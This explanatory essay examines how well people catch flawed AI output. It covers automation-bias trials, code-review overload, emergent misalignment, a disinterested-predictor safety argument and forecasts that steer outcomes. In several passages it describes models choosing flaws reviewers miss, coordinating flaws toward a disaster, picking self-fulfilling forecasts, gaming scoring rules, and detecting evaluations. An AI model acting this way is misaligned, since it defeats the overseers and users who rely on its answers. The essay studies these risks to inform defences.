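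*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on trust, run by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. No comparison group skipped the ten correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the trust they built.

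### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

As a model improves, its readers get less practice at finding flaws and have less reason to look. Suppose a check takes the accountant five minutes and always finds any flaw. She spends 50 minutes for each flaw she finds if one letter in ten is flawed, and about 83 hours if one in 1,000 is. At some point she will reasonably stop checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites research on automation in which people's bias toward trusting a tool grew as it performed well on average, which made the occasional failure harder to notice.

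Readers may check a better model's answers less carefully, which can cancel out the improvement. If 1,000 answers contain 100 flaws and very careful readers catch 95% of them, five get through. If a better model leaves only ten flaws but its readers relax and catch 40%, six get through. This reversal can happen only where checking used to be very good. If readers had caught 80% of the original 100 flaws, 20 would have got through. With the better model, at most ten would get through, even if nobody checked.

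This is hard to test directly. If 44 doctors each read six cases and one case in 1,000 contained an error, the experiment would most likely contain no errors. Researchers therefore plant errors in a large share of cases, 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and 50% in the trials below. People may be more alert when half the advice is bad than in ordinary use, but they may also be less careful with invented patients than with real ones.

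### Doctors who receive flawed advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. The other doctors received all six unchanged.

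Doctors with the unchanged advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6). On a broader score that also covered their evidence and proposed next steps, doctors with the unchanged advice averaged 84.9% and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%.

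These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points came from the other three, and the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% of those right. So they probably overcame most of the planted errors, but far from all. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the flawed advice may have done worse than 62%.

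The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues separates the two, although it used predictions from an imaging AI instead of a language model. Clinicians working alone made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time, according to Physician's Weekly. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. About four-fifths of the difference in accuracy between clinicians given good and bad advice therefore came from bad advice making them less accurate than they were alone.

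Explanations don't reliably help people catch bad outputs. When the biased model explained its answers, clinicians' accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 61.7% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The kind of explanation may matter more. Spitzer and colleagues compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Readers can test each step, but a list mostly gives them more plausible answers to choose from, which also seems to have misled the patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

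A newer trial tested whether a warning could direct doctors' attention to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

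Everyone in this trial received flawed advice, so it doesn't show how much the errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations worsened doctors' decisions, or whether the cues fully offset that effect. It also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light does address two of the four causes, since it offers a second opinion and shows a busy doctor where to focus. But models from different families may share an error, because developers train them on much of the same text. A green light on a shared error would probably make doctors less likely to catch it.

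Results from real practice look somewhat better. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases where a machine wrongly labelled an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. They could check the label against the recording itself, which is an independent source.

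In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They tried to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and could do little better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, and the analysis didn't count how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

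A high detection rate is not enough by itself, because a doctor who ignores every recommendation will never follow a planted error but will also lose the benefit of the good recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

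### Programmers who review generated code

In 2022, Perry and colleagues ran an early experiment on the same problem among programmers. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those assistants are long out of date, so the first result may not hold for current models. The second result is about people's confidence in their code, and newer studies still find something similar.

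Bappy and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's replies to include insecure code. Developers often accepted the code, including its use of MD5, an obsolete method of scrambling passwords. Security guidelines and warning messages reduced how much of the insecure code they used.

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with AI. The participants used Gemini CLI, an agent that can edit files and run commands, but they still had to judge its code as they would code from a chat window. The tasks involved security problems that participants weren't told about. One task was to build a page where users could update their profiles.

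None of the 14 put a security requirement in the first prompt, even though they had just been discussing security. (One sentence in the paper gives the number as 12, but the abstract and the other passages give it as zero.) Twelve also missed the flaws that the task didn't mention. They either didn't review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had problems.

One of the two who caught something saw that the program took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. This flaw is much like the one in the hotel's invoice page. The other finished the task, asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

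Asking the model worked for the engineer, although it did not work for Bowen Wan when she asked about her symptoms. The engineer asked for problems and could compare each one with the code, whereas a reader who is told that a plan is fine has nothing to check.

Fourteen participants are too few to estimate a detection rate, and one said he would not have accepted the same code at work. But lack of skill can't fully explain the missed flaws. Several participants named the relevant kinds of flaw in the interview but then didn't look for them, and one of the least experienced caught a flaw that more senior engineers missed. One engineer said that AI tools made him lazy and that he no longer read the code line by line.

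### When output grows faster than review

Even careful reviewers can fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues can review before merging it.) The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Much of the code came from agents such as Claude Code, so the speed of production reflects tools that can do more than output text. But reviewers would face the same problem if developers had pasted the code from a chat window.

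| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of the rise to AI, and their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

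Together, these figures imply that for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were doing more substantive reviewing, but about nine times as many changes went in without any human review.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat and infer that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out some loss of quality. A merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author and took about 20% longer to get from first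 review to merge, so reviewers weren't simply approving them. The study didn't count the flaws in the code, so it doesn't show whether reviewers missed a larger share of them.

Human review of agents' code may be becoming more common in public projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, only about 14% had none, the same as for human-written ones. They note that this conflicts with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Their results also depend on whether the developer who asked for a change counts as its reviewer, because that developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests.

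A simple model, which is assumed and not fitted to any of these data, shows how much a doubled workload could matter:

detection = 1 − e^(−kt)

Here t is the time a reviewer spends on each change, and k measures how easy the flaws are to find. The reviewer catches the same share of the remaining flaws in each extra minute, so they find the most in the first few minutes.

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 flaws and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 30 pass. If the number of changes doubles and the reviewers stay the same, each change gets half as much review time. Reviewers then catch 45% of the 200 flaws, and about 110 pass. To keep the number that pass at 30, they would have to catch 85%. That would take about 58% more time per change than they originally spent, for twice as many changes, so total review time would more than triple.

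Reviewers could instead give half of the changes the original amount of time and skip the rest. If the flaws are spread evenly, this is worse, because 130 pass (30 in the half they review and all 100 in the half they skip). If they can pick a half that contains 180 of the 200 flaws, only 74 pass (54 that they miss and 20 that they skip). A cue like the doctors' traffic light could therefore help more than extra reviewers, if it points to the right places.

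The model assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. For a reviewer without the necessary skill or source, k may be close to zero for some flaws, so even a long review would probably miss them. An AI with a misaligned aim could also choose flaws that its readers tend to miss.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Readers can keep up with a fast and capable AI model if checking its work takes far less effort than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. Such tasks have a high k in the assumed model. If k were ten times as large as in the example, reviewers with half the time would miss an average of about 0.5 flaws out of 200, instead of 110.

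A mathematical proof has this property if someone writes it in a formal language for a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step. The proof may run to 10,000 lines, but the mathematician has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. She can still make a mistake there, because the program will accept a valid proof of a theorem she didn't intend.

Writing a month's rota for 60 nurses is hard, but a spreadsheet can quickly confirm that nobody works two nights in a row or during their holiday. Looking up whether a cited court case exists is also much easier than researching the law.

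*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) contrasts accepting ordinary software because it seems to work with checking it against an explicit written specification. The paper cites enterprise studies that report 73% fewer security defects when developers put fixed security rules into the specification. Written rules make the code easier to check, but someone has to think of them first. None of the 14 engineers asked for security in their first prompts, so a test against those prompts would have passed the profile page that let anyone edit anyone else's details.

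A reversible trial can replace some of the reading. The bookkeeper from the earlier example could run the program on a copy of her customer records, compare the number of customers before and after, and look at a few of the deleted entries. If the program has merged two customers who share a name, she throws the copy away and has lost ten minutes. The same approach works for a new spreadsheet formula or a small batch of a recipe. It works only if the fault shows up quickly and the user can recognise it and undo the result. The bromide took months to make the man ill, and the reduced seizure drug exposed Wan to a danger she couldn't reverse.

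Diagnoses, legal arguments and policy advice are mostly hard to check, because the reader has to redo much of the original reasoning. Academic peer reviewers face the same problem. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to take clear prose as a sign of careful work, but that this shortcut stopped working once good prose took almost no effort to produce. A single author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a submission cycle. Kostakos expects AI to both write and review papers in the long run, and proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

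Omissions are the hardest flaws to check for. A manager who asks for a two-page summary of a 200-page report can confirm each sentence by finding the matching passage, but she has to read the whole report to find out whether the summary left out something important.

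## How a model's misaligned aims differ from its errors

When a summary omits an important page, a manager reading it usually can't tell whether the model made an error or had a misaligned aim. But errors occur without regard to their effects, so many do little damage. If a model selects its outputs for their consequences, the flaws in those outputs can reinforce one another and occur where they matter most.

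Suppose a water company asks a model for five things over a year: a program that sounds an alarm when a reservoir is too full, a formula that forecasts the water level, a procedure for testing the backup pump, a maintenance schedule for a valve, and an instruction sheet for the night shift. The reservoir floods the village below only if all five contain a specific flaw. If each flaw independently has a 1% chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all five is 0.01^5, or 10^-10. Among a million such companies, we would expect 0.0001 floods.

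A system that aims to cause the flood doesn't face those odds, because it can include all five flaws. The flood then happens only if the staff miss every one. If they have an independent 50% chance of catching each flaw, all five get through about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If they have a 95% chance, all five get through about once in three million attempts. Careful checking therefore helps a great deal, unless the system chooses flaws that people usually miss.

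Flaws that fit together don't prove that a model has an aim, because errors can share a cause. Suppose a model with no misaligned aim confuses feet with metres for one company in 1,000, and this gives each of the five flaws an independent 50% chance of occurring. All five would then occur together for about one company in 32,000, which is roughly 300,000 times the rate from the first calculation.

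A text-only model often writes each answer in a separate conversation, without knowing what it wrote in earlier ones. This makes an elaborate plan harder to carry out. But the flaws in its answers could still be consistent with each other if the same tendency, such as understating the risk of floods, affects every answer.

### Answers selected for their results

Agents are arguably dangerous because they select outputs to bring about an outcome, and adjust them when people try to prevent it. An oracle that selects answers only for their truth doesn't do this, even though its answers have effects too. This is a reply to people who argue that a model whose plans people follow is as dangerous as any agent, since the people carry out its actions for it.

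Suppose one surgeon operates when the chance that a lump is cancerous exceeds 10%, and another operates only when it exceeds 20%. Both ask an AI model about a lump that has a 5% chance of being cancerous. A model that follows the evidence answers 5% both times. A model that selects answers to bring about operations might tell the first surgeon 11% and the second 21%. Researchers could test for this by varying only what the reader is likely to do with the answer, although a model that recognised the test might pass it.

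The reply is right about questions of fact, but weaker when people ask for plans. If the water company asks for the cheapest way to maintain its reservoir, the model has to choose a plan by its consequences, even if everything it writes is true. In their 2025 proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, then telling it what happened after each action.

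In a forum discussion of that proposal, raymond d objected that it separates agents from other systems too sharply. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its top-rated move as its choice, although the program hasn't changed. Another participant suggested a spectrum based on training. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at the dangerous end, and a system whose training depends directly on its outputs and ignores their results would be at the safe end. Current language models fall in between, because developers train them partly on outcomes, but over shorter periods and with less connection to the outside world.

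The spectrum is more useful here than a strict division because it shows that restricting a model to text removes its tools but leaves any tendency it learned in training.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument about the safe end of the spectrum in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace misaligned aims to two features of current training. First, models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from it. Developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

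Bengio and colleagues propose a system, the Predictor, that would answer questions with probabilities. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on those assumptions and data and not on the answers' consequences, though an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

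The training data would separate facts from claims to discourage imitation. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can enter as a fact, while a flat-Earth society's statement enters only as a record that the society made it. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the statement is true rather than learn to write like its author.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers lead to. They can still train it to predict the results of releasing an answer. The rule forbids some ordinary business decisions, such as keeping whichever of ten saved versions had the happiest customers. People can record what happened after an answer and include it in the data for a later training run, but only as one more event for the Predictor to explain.

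Before releasing an answer, a guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the estimated increase reached a set threshold. To cause a large disaster, the Predictor would usually have to underestimate harm many times, in a pattern that kept the same disaster possible.

Bengio and colleagues consider a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. They suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of possible Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000. This is the reservoir calculation with 10,000 flaws instead of five. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

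The theorem itself is short:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

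The argument covers only misaligned aims that arise within the Predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, hostile inputs, rigged data, and interactions between Predictors. Even if the argument is sound, the Predictor could still give a wrong probability that a drug is safe, and a patient who takes the drug could be harmed.

### Where the safety argument is weakest

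The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Training is very good at finding rare networks. It reliably produces ones that predict text well, though a randomly initialised network almost never does. Bengio and colleagues would answer that training finds accurate networks because it rewards accuracy. Since nothing in their training rewards danger, dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident.

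That is plausible if danger requires thousands of unrelated mistakes, but less plausible if the mistakes can share a cause. Suppose the Predictor learns a slightly wrong concept of harm and counts an injury only if a doctor recorded it. This one mistake could cause thousands of wrong safety judgements, just as the confusion between feet and metres caused all five flaws at the reservoir. The guardrail relies on the same Predictor, so its checks would contain the same mistake.

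Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous if it kept a harmful plan possible. They expect this to be rare, because the misunderstanding would conflict with other statements in the data and training would penalise the conflict. But they can't calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that a proposed value of R is too small, but they couldn't prove that it is right.

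They also have to assume that individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is below the guardrail's threshold. If the effects add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10 and multiply the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%, although every answer passed the check. According to the paper, developers would have to establish how the small increases combine for each use.

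The paper also gives a weaker result that holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, which is safe if the total risk from the approved answers is low enough. But this result doesn't show that the imperfect versions developers could actually build would be safe.

The argument is most reassuring about disasters that need many coordinated mistakes, but it offers little reassurance about harm that needs only one ordinary mistake, such as when a patient is given the wrong dose and takes it the same evening.

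The argument also doesn't apply to current chatbots, whose developers train them to imitate people and then reward answers that people like. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, and the paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished method. Taking away a chatbot's tools restricts it to text but doesn't give it the training that the argument relies on.

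### Code that got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet

Researchers can test existing models for flaws that depend on something irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

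When the prompt did not describe where the code would be used, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Industrial control systems run equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The increase amounts to about 82 more vulnerable programs per 1,000.

The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers (50 tasks sent five times), of which 68 were vulnerable. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and we treat the answers as independent, we would expect one or two of the other 120 descriptions to show a gap at least this large by chance. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike chose its most striking results, since the company gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. CrowdStrike also sells security products,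 so it benefits when companies worry about vulnerable code.

The wider pattern is harder to explain by chance. CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are sensitive subjects for the Chinese Communist Party. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before some of those refusals, it had drafted a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

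CrowdStrike used another language model to judge whether the code was vulnerable, and this judge was right on 91% of 85 answers that a person had also rated. Its 9% error rate could have created the 8.2-point gap only if it made different mistakes when the code mentioned Tibet.

In a second experiment, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

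These results show that the model's code changed with the prompt, but not that the model aimed to harm anyone. One answer, for a financial institution in Tibet, contained secret keys and an insecure way of reading users' data, but it wasn't valid PHP, the programming language it was meant to use. A model trying to damage the institution through security flaws would do better to write code that ran. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work.

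Whatever the cause, a general security benchmark could miss the problem. DeepSeek-R1's 19% baseline was close to the 16% that Uren gives for a Western open model. A developer who chose DeepSeek-R1 because of that baseline and then told it that her employer was a Uyghur charity might get worse code than the benchmark suggested.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

CrowdStrike suggests that the explanation is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes its answers harmful on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they further trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

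Betley and colleagues' model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how widely the effect spreads. When they trained a model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned from the code's apparent purpose.

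Later studies produced the same effect with other data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty roughly halved that share.

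Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a pattern of internal activity that exists before the extra training and is linked to the kind of character the model is imitating. Blocking the pattern during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a model without the extra training produced misalignment. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to misalignment in the models tested.

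In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the training data. The trained model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure probably overstates how well distance would predict harmfulness for a single prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the internal layer with the strongest correlation.

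Li and colleagues also reformatted the training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The internal pattern linked to misalignment after training on medical advice was similar to the one after training on financial advice, but almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. A single shared evil character would not easily explain that difference.

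*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect varied between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which answers would become misaligned. The explanations may be partly compatible, since a pattern that exists before training could still respond more strongly to familiar prompts.

A safety test can therefore miss the problem if its questions differ too much from the narrow training data. A single overall score can also hide what has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with almost the same overall rate can differ substantially in which kinds they show.

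The harmful answers in emergent misalignment share a tendency, so they are not just unrelated errors. But these experiments don't show a model placing flaws so that together they produce a chosen result. Many of the answers would also be easy to catch, since someone who asks how to earn money will probably notice if the reply recommends a crime. Bengio and colleagues note that other tests have found models deceiving people or changing their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

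Emergent misalignment also bears on the Predictor's safety argument. The narrow training changed answers to many unrelated questions at once, although nobody rewarded harmful answers to them. A shared cause like this could make coordinated mistakes much more common than the 10^-20,000 calculation suggests. But the affected models had already learned to imitate people, including people who give harmful advice, and the Predictor's training is meant to avoid that. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model with their method to see whether it becomes safer. Training the resulting model on the 6,000 examples of insecure code would test whether the method also prevents the effect that Betley and colleagues found.

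## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An AI system that makes no errors and has no misaligned aims can still influence events, because people act on its forecasts. If an app shows 10,000 drivers a forecast that the ring road will be clear, many of them will take that road and it will fill up. If suppliers trust a forecast that a shop is about to close, they may stop giving it credit and so cause it to close.

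Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Long before machine learning, some social scientists doubted that anyone could correctly predict social events in public, since people would react to the prediction. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), economists answered this objection in 1954 by proving that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and make a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people react to it. For a probability, at least one such forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

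If people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once it is published. Suppose a flood will kill 40 people if a town stays home and nobody if it evacuates, and the town evacuates only when the forecast is more than ten deaths. Any forecast above ten then results in no deaths, and any forecast of ten or fewer results in 40, so every number that could be published would be wrong.

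### A company whose profit depends on the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a simple rule for how a public forecast affects a company:

profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × public forecast

Suppose a company's undisturbed profit, which is what it would earn if nobody saw a forecast, is 6. If an oracle publishes a forecast of 6, investors and customers react and the company earns 7.8, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong.

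A self-consistent forecast x has to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. A developer could also reach this number unintentionally, by retraining the system on the latest profit each time. Its forecasts would go from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, and keep approaching 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this under certain conditions, one of which is that the world doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model.

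The accurate forecast therefore raises the company's profit by 75%, although the system has no stake in the company. No accurate forecast would be neutral, because the only published number that would leave the profit at 6 is 3, which would be wrong.

### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a bank can survive as long as its customers don't all withdraw their money at once. If a trusted oracle forecasts that the bank will fail, they rush to withdraw and it fails. If the oracle forecasts that it will survive, they leave their money where it is and it survives. Either forecast comes true once published, so the bank's accounts can't determine which one to choose, and the choice decides whether the bank fails.

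*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives a version with probabilities, in which the self-consistent forecasts are a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a bank run. Across 100 separate banks like this one, we would expect 10 runs if the oracle always published the lowest forecast and 90 if it always published the highest. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find both records accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while no feasible test can tell its predictions from the true results.

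The choice doesn't have to come from an aim. Under the same formula, a published forecast of 50% leads to a run 47.6% of the time, and a forecast of 70% leads to one 71.8% of the time. If developers keep correcting the forecast to match what happened, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. For most of the banks, an arbitrary initial setting would then determine whether a run happens. A self-consistent model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest possible expected error.

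In their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Heitzig considers this choice more dangerous than the influence itself, because a capable system could learn to choose prophecies that lead to outcomes it favours.

### When a bad outcome earns a better score

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives the best average score for reporting honest probabilities. This holds only if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

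In the bank example, an honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain would make one 94.6% likely, and the expected squared error would be only 0.054. A system that picked the forecast with the lowest expected error would therefore announce that a run is certain, even if it had no goal involving banks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't self-consistent. If developers know a limit on how strongly the world reacts to forecasts, they can design a rule that keeps the resulting inaccuracy as small as they like for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

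Scoring can also distort advice about what to do. Suppose a charity wants to fund whichever of two job programmes is more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance and the second has 25%. If the system reports both honestly, the charity picks the first, and the system's expected score is −0.69 under a common logarithmic scoring rule. If it falsely gives the first programme a 20% chance, the charity picks the second, and the system's expected score rises to −0.56 because the outcome of a programme that will probably fail is easier to predict than one with even odds. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses a similar case with two options.

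Hudson proposes to fix this by questioning two systems and giving each one its own score minus the other's. Neither system then gains by steering the charity to the more predictable programme, since that would raise both scores equally. In toy experiments, this kind of training prevented manipulation and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that both systems know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

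### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to score only the answers that nobody reads. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that software can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces its answer, and a random draw occasionally hides that answer from everyone.
3. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
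4. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the real profit, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score.

The reward is:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here R is the reward, and E is the event that the answer is hidden. I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity being forecast, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². Because the reward is always zero when people read the answer, the oracle can improve its expected reward only by scoring better on hidden answers, which can't influence F. Its best answer is therefore the average value it would expect for F if nobody read the answer.

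This also removes any reward for manipulating readers. Even if an answer persuaded someone to release the oracle, the oracle would earn no reward for it. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies with undisturbed profits from 0 to 25, using the profit rule above. They trained a small neural network only on the hidden answers. Its error fell to zero on those answers but not on the answers that people read. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, a fully trained oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the real profit to 7.8. For the most profitable company, it forecasts 25 and the real profit is 32.5.

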